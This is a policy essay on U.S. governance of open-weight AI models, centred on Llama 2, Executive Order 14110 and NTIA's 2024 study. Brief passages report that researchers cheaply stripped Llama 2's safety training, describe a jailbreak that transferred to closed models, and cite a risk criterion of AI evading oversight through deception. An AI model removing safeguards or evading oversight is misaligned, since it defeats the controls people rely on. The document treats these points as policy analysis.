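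Ding and Jensen both thought companies should not be the only judges. Jensen suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before they go on sale, but expected that working out what companies should report would take a generation. Just before Warner raised the question of trust, Senator Angus King had asked the witnesses to send the committee four problems that Congress should address, because it could not start writing legislation until it knew what it was trying to solve.

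### China and Alibaba

Warner had opened the hearing by arguing that open weights posed a security risk. He said that publishing the weights and code of highly capable models helped foreign governments as well as start-ups, universities and hobbyists. He said those governments would use the models, many of them from American companies, for military and intelligence work.

Senator James Lankford asked how the committee should think about partnerships with Chinese companies, and mentioned Alibaba. LeCun said Meta did not operate in China because of the country's rules on privacy and its control of information. When Lankford pressed him about Alibaba, LeCun said Alibaba offered Llama 2 through its cloud service "outside of the PRC", then added that he did not know.

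Alibaba had announced the opposite eight weeks earlier. Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Brings Meta’s Next-Gen AI Model to Mainland* (2023) reported that on 25 July Alibaba's cloud division said it was the first to offer tools for training and running every Llama 2 model in China. Reuters reported that Alibaba's Chinese business customers could build programs on the model. Fortune (2023) described this as an agreement between Meta and Alibaba to bring Llama 2 to the Chinese market. LeCun was a scientist with no role in Meta's products, so he may simply have been mistaken, but he gave the committee a wrong answer on a central point.

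Ding said the United States could either try to stop all technical secrets from reaching China or accept some leaks and "run faster" by staying open to ideas and partners around the world. He favoured the second policy, citing American export controls on satellites, which had pushed Chinese buyers towards European suppliers.

Lankford objected that satellites were a mature technology by then, while AI was still at an early stage, when sharing gives away the most. Senator Michael Bennet agreed and said weak protection of American space technology had already helped China become a close competitor. The objection applies less to Llama 2 than to joint research, because Meta published a finished model that was well behind the best American ones.

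### Did the United States gain more than its rivals?

LeCun claimed that by publishing current AI tools, Americans could improve the underlying models faster than adversaries could obtain and build on them. This had some support from Ding's research, which had found that China was much better at making breakthroughs than at spreading them through its economy. By his count, 29 Chinese universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 159 in the United States. If both countries receive the same free model, the one with more engineers who can adapt it should benefit more.

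But this evidence is about whole economies, while Warner was worried about military and intelligence use. A military laboratory could use the model with only a small team and a copy of the weights. A country that is behind may also gain more from a free model than the leader does. Ding testified that Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT and that Chinese models performed worse than it even on questions in Chinese. Llama 2 gave those developers an American model that Meta could not switch off.

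Chinese institutions used Llama for military research. In November 2024, news outlets reported that Chinese researchers with military links had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence, and that two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer had used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare. The reports did not show that Chinese forces had used the results in the field.

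Senators returned to the subject in April 2025 at a hearing on Meta's dealings with China, where Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, testified (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*). In Dailymotion captions of what appears to be that hearing, a questioner says that Chinese researchers had used Llama for "AI weapons" and that it helped power DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system. The second claim is only partly right. DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, was its own, but the company also released smaller versions built on later Llama models. Wynn-Williams was not a strong witness on either claim because she had left Facebook years before Meta released LLaMA.

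Alibaba's own models suggest that Chinese companies did not depend on Llama 2. Fortune reported that Alibaba published the first open models in its Qwen series in early August 2023, less than a month after Llama 2 was released, so it must have been working on them before that release. Alibaba's researchers wrote that they had followed the training approach of the earlier LLaMA, so they did learn from Meta's openness, but mainly from its published methods and not from the weights of Llama 2.

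The best open-weight models are now Chinese, though they are some months behind the strongest American models. This counts against LeCun's hope that openness would make an American model the lasting standard. The strongest American models come from companies that keep their weights private, which also weakens his claim that openness was the only known way to stay ahead.

The evidence suggests that openness helped both countries and did not by itself preserve an American lead. It does not show that Meta should have withheld Llama 2. China had its own skilled researchers and large companies, and nobody can know how quickly they would have advanced without Meta's models. If American companies had published nothing, Chinese open models might have become the standard even sooner.

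### Forums and bills from October to December

Schumer and his three colleagues held eight more AI Insight Forums between 24 October and 6 December. Subjects included innovation, elections, liability, long-term risks and national security, but no forum was devoted to open models. Mackenzie Arnold's warning about liability rules came in a statement for the forum on privacy and liability. The forums led to the policy roadmap of May 2024, which imposed no duties.

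Blumenthal had hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, but he and Hawley did not introduce a licensing bill in 2023. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted in a September 2024 copy of its entry, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

Three narrower bills could have affected companies that publish models:

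| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Remove Section 230 protection in cases involving generative AI | Senator Ted Cruz blocked a request for immediate passage in December 2023 |
| Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Require reports and risk assessments for AI in important or high-risk uses | A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate did not vote |
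| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo | Have the Federal Trade Commission set rules on disclosing training data and other information | No vote in the House |

None of these bills would have barred Meta from publishing weights or required it to get permission first. The Section 230 bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced in June, would have removed one possible defence if someone sued Meta over Llama 2's output, but the claimant would still have needed a legal basis for the case. Thune and Klobuchar's bill focused on how companies used AI, so it would mainly have affected businesses that used Llama 2 in areas such as hiring or healthcare.

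Of the three bills, the Beyer-Eshoo bill, introduced on 22 December, came closest to changing Meta's practices, because it could have required the company to disclose more about the training data of widely used models. All three expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

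## The October 2023 executive order and open model weights

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's broadest measure on AI. In section 4.6, he directed the Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights are widely available. In section 4.2, he required companies to tell the government about the largest models they were developing. Neither section prohibited publishing weights. Meta had trained Llama 2 with less than a hundredth of the computing power that triggered the reporting duty.

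The executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is about 20,000 words long and covers subjects from immigration to healthcare. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it mostly required reports, almost all from within the government. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the administration had built on the July voluntary commitments and that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

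### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Both sections apply to a "dual-use foundation model", and a model has to meet five conditions to count as one. The largest Llama 2 model clearly met four of them:

| Condition | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|
| Trained on broad data | Yes: about 2 trillion tokens of text |
| Generally uses self-supervision | Yes: it learned by predicting the next token |
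| Has at least tens of billions of parameters | Yes: 70 billion |
| Applicable across a wide range of contexts | Yes: it could write, summarise, answer questions and program |
| Performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or could easily be modified to do so | Probably not |

Self-supervision means that the correct answers come from the training data. The model guesses the next token in a passage, and the guess is compared with the token that actually follows, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Meta also used human examples and ratings to make Llama 2-Chat, which the word "generally" in the order's definition allows.

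The size condition excludes Llama 2 7B and includes the 34-billion-parameter model that Meta held back. The 13-billion-parameter model is harder to classify because "tens of billions" normally suggests 20 billion or more, though a strict regulator could argue that 13 billion was close enough. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* that parameter counts had little to do with a model's capabilities. He had a point, because a developer can make a small model more capable by training it on more or better data.

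### Was Llama 2 dangerous enough?

The fifth condition comes with three examples of a serious risk. Because the words "such as" introduce them, an agency could have added others.

- **Weapons.** The model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Tristan Harris had told senators something close to this about Llama 2, but later trials with other models give his claim little support.
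- **Cyberattacks.** The model enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Llama 2 failed about 70 per cent of the short programming problems in the HumanEval test, so it was a poor candidate.
- **Loss of control.** The model can evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Nothing in Meta's published results suggested that Llama 2 could do this.

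The phrase "could be easily modified" matters a great deal for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can try to modify it. Removing a model's refusals is easy but only exposes abilities the model already has, while training it on specialist material can add new ones. Turning Llama 2 into a competent weapons adviser would probably have required someone to supply much of the expertise, and that is hard to call an easy modification.

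The order sets no test for "high levels of performance". GitHub (2024), Microsoft's software hosting service, told NTIA that open source developers needed to know which tasks and performance levels would count. Mowshowitz had already answered a similar complaint in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. He expected the government to judge each threat for itself, and pointed out that laws against fraud work without a precise technical definition of fraud. That answer is reasonable for an official examining one model, but it is less helpful to developers of open models, who need to know what counts before they publish the weights.

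Early readers disagreed about how much the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered. CNAS (2023), a national security think tank, took it to refer to highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Sinofsky thought that everything on the market already fitted it, and that the internet could do the same things without AI. The CNAS reading is closer to the text, because the words "high levels of performance" and "substantially lowering the barrier" would be unnecessary if every chatbot qualified. Mowshowitz agreed that current models posed no such threat, and believed the administration thought so too. On that view, Llama 2 was not a dual-use foundation model in October 2023, although the order contains no list of models to confirm this.

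### Why safeguards did not count

A model meets the definition even if its developer includes technical safeguards meant to stop users from using its dangerous abilities. An official applying the definition therefore has to consider what the model could do without those safeguards.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model included models released with safeguards against misuse. This made sense for Llama 2, because Meta had also published the base version without safeguards. Under the order, Meta could not have used the chat version's refusals to argue that Llama 2 fell outside the definition.

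The rule treats open and closed models alike, even though a user with the weights can remove safeguards much more thoroughly than a user typing prompts into a website. OpenAI therefore could not have relied on GPT-4's refusals either. The rule covers only models with a dangerous ability behind the safeguards, and there was little evidence that Llama 2 had one.

### What section 4.6 asked for

Biden wrote that publishing the weights of such a model can bring "substantial benefits to innovation" but also "substantial security risks", such as the removal of the model's safeguards. He gave Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo two tasks, to carry out through the head of NTIA, a Commerce agency, and in consultation with the Secretary of State.

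The first was a public consultation with companies, academics, civil society groups and others. It had to cover the risks, benefits and other implications of widely available weights, including:

- the risks when people fine-tune these models (train them further on new data) or remove their safeguards
- the benefits for innovation and research, including research into AI safety
- voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage the risks and make the most of the benefits

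The second task was a report to the President, based on public input and advice from any other agencies Raimondo considered relevant. It had to set out the benefits, risks and implications, and recommend policies and regulations. She had 270 days for both tasks, so the report was due on 26 July 2024.

The order did not define "widely available" beyond giving the example of weights posted publicly on the internet. That example applied regardless of how the weights became public, so Section 4.6 could cover a leak like LLaMA's as well as a planned release like Llama 2's, whereas the July commitments had dealt only with theft and leaks.

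If no open model of the time was dangerous enough to meet the definition, Biden had ordered a study of models that did not yet exist. Restricting such models would be odd, but studying them makes sense. Amodei and Bengio had told the Senate in July that they worried mainly about the open models of the next few years, and a report due in mid-2024 could have given the government some time to prepare for them.

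Section 4.6 did not require Meta to delay its next model, apply for permission or consult anyone, and it did not commit the President to follow the recommendations in NTIA's report. Meta published the weights of Llama 3 in April 2024 and those of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July, three days before the report was due. In the report, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions.

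### Biological risks and the publication of models

Section 4.4 also touched on open weights, but only through the word "publication," which most naturally includes publishing a model's weights. Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate whether people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Secretary then had to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that posed such a risk. The immediate result, however, was a report, as in section 4.6.

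Biden also ordered a framework to encourage companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, which could be used in an attack, to screen their orders and customers. Federal agencies that fund biological research would then require funding recipients to buy from companies that followed the framework.

The day after the signing, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani praised this approach in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, calling it defending attack surfaces. They argued that controlling materials may be far more feasible than controlling access to AI, and noted that malicious people already knew how to make anthrax.

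Screening is well suited to open weights because it works the same way whether the customer got advice from ChatGPT, a textbook or a private copy of Llama 2. But it catches only people who need to order genetic material. Anthrax, the example Harris reportedly used, comes from a bacterium found in nature, so an attacker might never place an order.

### The duty to report

For section 4.2 Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The companies had to report on three subjects:

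- **Training.** What they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process from sophisticated threats.
- **Weights.** Who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them.
- **Red-teaming.** How the model performed in relevant tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

The order's reporting requirement on model weights fits a closed model best. OpenAI could name the few organisations that held GPT-4's weights and describe how the weights were secured. After an open release, a developer can say who owns the weights, but it cannot know who possesses them and has little to protect. The order required companies to describe their protections but set no minimum standard, so a company that planned to publish its weights could presumably have complied by saying so.

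Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency, to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on four subjects: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The July commitments had asked companies to test for much the same things.

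Buchanan described the duty in stronger terms than the text supports. He said the administration was using the Defense Production Act to make sure that companies were "actually doing the safety tests", and that they had to hand over detailed results before releasing their systems. Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not plainly require them to run any tests, and it did not mention release. Mowshowitz noted that a company might test less to avoid having bad results to report, but that one with nothing to report would look careless.

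A company that reported its training plans on an ongoing basis would probably have alerted the government well before a release, when a warning about open weights is most useful. But section 4.2 gave officials no power to block the release.

### How far Llama 2 was from the threshold

The Commerce Department could decide which models and computing clusters the duty covered, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did, interim thresholds applied:

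| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre with very fast internal connections |

The estimate of 8.4 × 10²³ operations for Llama 2 70B assumes six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six come from running the model forwards to make a prediction, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the weights. Dividing the threshold by the estimate gives:

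10²⁶ ÷ (8.4 × 10²³) ≈ 119

The threshold was therefore about 120 times Llama 2's training compute. To reach it with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 238 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. Training all four Llama 2 models, including the one Meta held back, took only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule of thumb is approximate, but it would have to underestimate the compute by a factor of more than 100 for Llama 2 to have reached the threshold.

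The computing power used to train Llama 2 was more than eight times the threshold for biological models, but that threshold did not apply because Meta had trained Llama 2 on ordinary text. The cluster threshold was also very high by the standards of 2023. A cluster with that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, could have trained Llama 2 70B in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Meta's models grew quickly after that. In July 2024 the company reported that it had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens:

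| Model | Training compute (operations) | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 0.08% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 0.16% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.84% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

In one year Meta had increased the compute used to train its largest open model about 45 times, and the model was still below the executive order's reporting threshold. A further 2.6-fold increase would have crossed it. Meta would then have had to file reports, but it could still have published the weights.

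### What the threshold missed

Narayanan and colleagues noted that every open model released by October 2023 fell well below 10²⁶ operations. They doubted that a compute threshold, or any other criterion fixed in advance, could predict how risky a particular model would be, but thought the required reports could still give the government a better overall picture. They also warned that burdensome reporting might split the industry in two, with some developers keeping their models just under the threshold.

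Their most important objection for open weights was that a user can fine-tune an open model to change its behaviour, using a tiny fraction of the original computation, and would not have to report the result. Training Llama 2 70B on another billion tokens, for example, takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 1/2,000 of the original training and about 1/240,000 of the reporting threshold.

The order does not explain how to count compute when someone fine-tunes a model that already exceeds the reporting threshold. A literal reader could add the original developer's compute to the user's, since both went into training the model. On that reading, a small company that adapted a very large open model might have had to report it. The problem did not arise with Llama 2, because no realistic amount of fine-tuning would have brought its total compute near 10²⁶ operations.

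Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. A foreign laboratory could have rented American computers to adapt Llama 2 without coming close to that threshold, although Senator Warner had warned in September that foreign governments would use American open models for military and intelligence work.

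Mowshowitz defended the threshold as the best tool available. He thought the government might one day need to lower it, because as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. He also accepted that cheaper computing would gradually bring a growing number of harmless models over a fixed threshold, but thought their developers could file a very short report.

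### How section 4.6 came to be written

The best-known claim about the order's drafting is that RAND, the research organisation that later published the study of AI and biological attacks, helped write it. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to demand details of its role. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty and the study of open weights.

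According to Cruz's letter, Matheny acknowledged before the signing that RAND was helping, while a RAND spokesperson described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

Cruz also pointed to RAND's links with closed-model developers. Matheny was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. These links make it fair to ask whether RAND's advice favoured closed models. But the letter is a hostile source. Cruz presents the order as a plan to control speech, and he calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, although most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

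None of this shows who proposed section 4.6. Cruz did not mention the section or any Llama model, and Buchanan did not mention open weights when he described how the order developed from the commitments. Neither account shows that Llama 2 prompted the study.

The circumstantial evidence that Llama 2 influenced section 4.6 is suggestive but weak. Biden signed the order 15 weeks after Meta released Llama 2 and less than seven weeks after Harris told senators that his team had stripped the model's safeguards. The removal of safeguards is the one risk that section 4.6 names. Warner had also asked Biden in July to do more about open models. But LLaMA had leaked months earlier, and people had already altered Stable Diffusion to produce abusive images. Officials would have had enough reason to study open weights even if Meta had never released Llama 2.

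### Alarm among open-model developers

In early November the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter of protest. The signatories included Arthur Mensch of the French open-model developer Mistral, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, according to the Press Herald. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. He and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google's AI laboratory, said the order could also affect open source developers.

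The engineer Colin McNamara, who describes himself as a signatory, summarised the case in *Open Source AI* (2023). He objected to the order's broad definitions, which he thought would stifle innovation and favour well-funded companies. He argued that people can find and fix the flaws in open models, while closed models lack oversight. He also wanted the administration to keep talking to open source developers.

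The complaint about definitions was stronger because the fifth condition left so much to officials' judgment. The complaint about cost was weak for the open models of 2023 because none of them reached the threshold. Mowshowitz pointed out that a company that could afford 10²⁶ operations could also afford to write a report.

Much of the alarm was about what might follow the order. The Press Herald described it as a plan for "testing and approval guidelines", but it contained no approval process. Narayanan and colleagues found no licensing or liability provisions in it and judged it, on balance, good news for openness, though they accepted that a register of large models could lead to licences.

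Some critics suspected that the leading companies had shaped the order to protect themselves. Sinofsky wrote that these companies wanted to thwart open source and had influenced the text through lobbyists and White House contacts. In February 2024 Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, called parts of the order, including its approach to open source, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Regulatory capture is an industry's control of the rules meant to govern it. Horowitz's firm had invested in AI start-ups, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

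The charge fits section 4.6 poorly, because closed-model companies would have gained most from a ban or a licensing requirement, and Biden instead ordered a consultation in which their opponents could take part. He also told federal agencies to promote competition in AI. Narayanan and colleagues suggested that this might lead the Federal Trade Commission to look at companies that stop rivals from using a model's output to train their own models. Meta's licence for Llama 2 contained such a restriction.

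### Mozilla's joint statement

In the same week Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which defended open models. The statement does not mention the order, so it is evidence of the wider debate rather than a response to section 4.6. On safety and security, the signatories called openness "an antidote, not a poison". They accepted that open models carry risks and that people can abuse them, but argued that the same is true of proprietary technology, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

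More than 1,800 people signed, including Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta; Deborah Raji, the academic at Schumer's first forum; and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative, which had refused to recognise Llama 2's licence as open source. The statement showed broad support for openness but gave the government little guidance on any particular model, because the signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open source AI.

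### The case for limits

People who wanted tighter control of AI mostly reacted with what Mowshowitz called cautious optimism. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, thought the White House's summary of the order was a good start that did not go far enough. Narayanan and colleagues mention a recent paper from the research organisation GovAI that recommended licences, liability, audits and, in some cases, not releasing a model at all. Biden adopted none of those measures for open weights.

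Mowshowitz wanted the government to go much further. He did not want open models to keep up with the leading companies' models, and he could not see how unrestricted access to the most capable AI for many people would end well.

He disagreed mainly with Ng, who argued in *Keep Open Source Free* (2023) that governments should not stifle open source development, and that regulating a technology differs from regulating its uses. Casado also warned, in a statement published on Senator Schumer's website, that restrictions would harm academic research and leave AI to "an exclusive elite".

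Mowshowitz replied that once a model's weights are public, somebody will do whatever the model or a modified version of it makes possible, and that merely forbidding some uses will not stop them. Policing uses would also require far more intrusive monitoring than policing the few places with enough computing power to train a very large model.

For Llama 2, Ng had the better argument. The model's likely misuses, such as fraud and spam, were already illegal, and there was little sign that it made a catastrophe more likely. Mowshowitz's argument holds only if a model is so dangerous that a single misuse is intolerable, and he agreed that no model was that dangerous yet.

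One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought that people worried about AI risk might be underrating the order's vocabulary. The reader argued that the administration had made later rules much easier to draft by putting terms such as "model weights" and compute thresholds into an official document. The order defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine its outputs, and NTIA could use that definition as a starting point for its study.

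## The Commerce Department study of open weights and policy up to 2026

On 30 July 2024 NTIA reported that it had too little evidence to justify restricting open-weight models, and advised the government to monitor them. President Trump revoked the order that required the study six months later. His administration has since encouraged open models, and in 2026 it reportedly left them out of a framework for testing advanced AI before release. Meta can still publish weights and did so again in October 2026, but it is keeping a more advanced model private.

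### The call for comments

NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024 and gave the public 30 days to answer. It asked how to define "open" and "widely available", how the risks and benefits of open models compared with those of closed ones, and what legal or voluntary measures might help. It also asked how long open models usually take to match closed ones, because that is roughly how much warning the government gets before a closed model's capabilities become openly available.

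Estimates in the 332 comments of how far open models lagged behind closed ones varied widely. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted the government to license the most powerful models, put the gap at about a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI calculated that an open model had needed about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but that Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 after only about eight. The eight-month figure is too short if programming is counted, since Llama 2 was still far behind GPT-3.5 at writing code.

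Meta told NTIA that nobody could give a general estimate of how soon an open model catches up with a closed one. It said the answer depended on developers' business models and on whether people downloaded Llama 2 from Meta or used it through a cloud service. How people get a model affects who uses it, but hardly affects how soon it catches up.

Meta may have had more influence on the method, or it may only have agreed with the majority. It asked NTIA to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and older technologies. Microsoft, Mozilla, GitHub and many others asked for much the same, and NTIA adopted the approach. The comparison suited Meta because harms that closed models or search engines cause just as easily would not justify singling out open weights.

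The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the test but cited Evo, an AI model that works with DNA, RNA and proteins, as a reason for caution. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to leave dangerous abilities out of an open model is "far from final". The case is evidence of how quickly people can add to an open model, but it does not show actual harm, because these viruses are not known to cause disease.

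### Marginal risk as a test

NTIA defined marginal risk as the additional risk that widely available weights create compared with closed models or other technologies. It counted a risk only if it met three conditions:

- **Open weights increase it.** A risk that is just as large with closed models does not count.
- **Large models increase it.** A risk that is just as large with search engines, or with AI models too small for the executive order's definition, does not count.
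- **Future releases would increase it.** The risk has to go beyond what people can already do with published weights.

If a criminal uses Llama 2 to write a fraudulent email that ChatGPT would have written equally well, the open weights add no risk unless OpenAI would have noticed and closed the account. Even then, the added risk may be small if the criminal could have written a decent email unaided. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits, so research that people could do just as well with a closed model did not count as a benefit of Llama 2's open weights.

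The condition about future releases matters mainly for policies that restrict weights. Once Llama 2 was public, another model of similar ability added little marginal risk. The problem with this condition is that total risk can grow a great deal over a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, even if no single release adds much. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another, but it did not explain how to add up many small increases in risk.

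The test also depends on evidence that tends to arrive late, because most researchers study models that developers have already released. NTIA admitted that proof strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public. This is a serious weakness because nobody can reverse a release, and it is the main reason NTIA wanted the government to study closed models as an early warning.

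### What NTIA found

NTIA weighed risks and benefits in four areas, and added a chapter on effects that nobody could yet predict:

| Area | Main risks | Main benefits | NTIA's view of the marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Cyber defence, safety research and outside audits | Unclear, and none yet for weapons |
| Geopolitics | Rival countries build on American models | Other countries adopt American models and standards | Unknown |
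| Society | Sexual abuse images, deepfakes, disinformation and discrimination | Research for the public good and tests for bias | Higher for abuse images, mixed for the rest |
| Competition and research | A false impression of competition | Cheaper access for small companies and academics | Depends on access to computing power and data |

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, helped people with weapons more than information already on the internet did. This was a firm statement, given how few and small the studies were. NTIA was less sure about future models, especially any trained on specialist biological or chemical data.

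The study's clearest finding of harm concerned sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. NTIA concluded that open models had increased this risk beyond that posed by closed models and older technology. But the models responsible were small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has 860 million parameters, and NTIA's definition of dual-use foundation models excluded those with fewer than 10 billion. The strongest evidence against open weights therefore came from models outside the study's formal scope, which a restriction on dual-use foundation models would not have covered.

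The main geopolitical concern was that open weights could undermine American controls on chip exports. Those controls make it harder for countries such as China to train advanced models, but a country that downloads a finished model can skip the training. OpenAI told NTIA that it had been able to disrupt state-linked hackers using ChatGPT partly because it controlled access to the model. NTIA noted that this case also weakens the argument against open weights, because the hackers had used a closed model when open ones were available.

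NTIA was also cautious about the economic benefits. A start-up can build a product on Llama 2's weights, but it still cannot afford to train a rival to Meta's next model. Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024, while the requested budget for a national AI research resource was $2.6 billion over six years.

### Llama models as evidence

NTIA used Llama 2 as evidence both for and against open weights. It cited researchers who had removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter chat model for less than $200 while keeping its performance. That makes the $800 figure that Tristan Harris reportedly gave senators seem plausible.

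The evidence of actual misuse was weaker. NTIA cited a report from the security company CrowdStrike that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. NTIA wrote in the main text that Llama 2 "may have helped", but in a note that it had. Even if it did help, the incident doesn't show that the criminals needed it. A closed model or an existing hacking tool might have worked equally well, and under NTIA's own test, whether the risk counts depends on that comparison.

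Researchers had also found a way around Llama 2's safeguards that worked on GPT-4 and Claude, so an attacker could practise on a private copy of Llama 2 before attacking a closed model. But the developers of closed models could use the same research to fix the flaw. NTIA also counted Llama 2's use in research on training models with human feedback as a benefit.

The Llama models also exposed a problem with the executive order's definition. NTIA set the minimum at 10 billion parameters, which settled the doubt about whether the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was large enough to count. But that minimum excluded Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, even though it beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

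In this comparison, NTIA wrote that Llama 2 70B "does meet the definition" of a dual-use foundation model. The sentence is about parameter counts, so NTIA probably meant only that the model was large enough. Taken literally, it would mean that NTIA considered Llama 2 dangerous enough to qualify, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's finding that no current model added to the risk from weapons.

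### Three policy options

NTIA considered three broad approaches for the government:

- **Restrict open weights.** The government could ban some releases, require licences, control exports or make developers widen access in stages. This might keep dangerous models from attackers and slow rival countries. It would also hold back research, could drive developers abroad, and would achieve little if other countries published similar models. Some commenters argued that publishing weights is protected speech under the First Amendment, as some courts have found for software code.
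- **Monitor and prepare to respond.** The government could collect evidence and act on specific risks. This would keep most of the benefits of openness, but it would cost public money and could burden small companies with requests for information.
- **Accept or promote openness.** The government could leave risks to industry, or actively support open models with subsidies and purchasing rules. Companies would face the least regulation, but officials would know less about the dangers and have fewer ways to respond.

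NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It also thought an early ban would cut off much of the research needed to settle the question.

### How monitoring would have worked

Under the plan, officials would collect evidence about models and their uses, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if a model's marginal risks substantially outweighed its marginal benefits.

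For the first step, NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models and, where the law allowed, to require them. Closed models were ahead, so their abilities were a good guide to what open models could soon do. NTIA also wanted criteria for which models needed testing before a developer published their weights. Under that recommendation, a company in Meta's position could still have published its models' weights, but would have had to let someone test the most capable models first.

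The second step included measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a closed model and the same ability appearing in an open one. Officials would have to finish their work within that time, which estimates in the comments put at between six and 18 months. NTIA's own study took nine months from the order to publication and recommended collecting more evidence.

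For the third step, NTIA kept the option of restricting access to certain models, including a complete ban on distributing them. It suggested that existing export law might provide some of the powers needed, but did not examine the legal question in detail. It also listed measures that do not restrict the weights, such as better email filters against fraud and controls on dangerous materials.

An appendix illustrates the process with a model that helps someone make a weapon. Officials would ask how much expertise the person still needs and how easily they can get the materials. The possible responses are to restrict models (both open weights and access to closed models), to restrict materials, or to control how customers fine-tune closed models:

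| Where a person can get the materials | Average person | Graduate or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Nothing |
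| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Nothing | Nothing |

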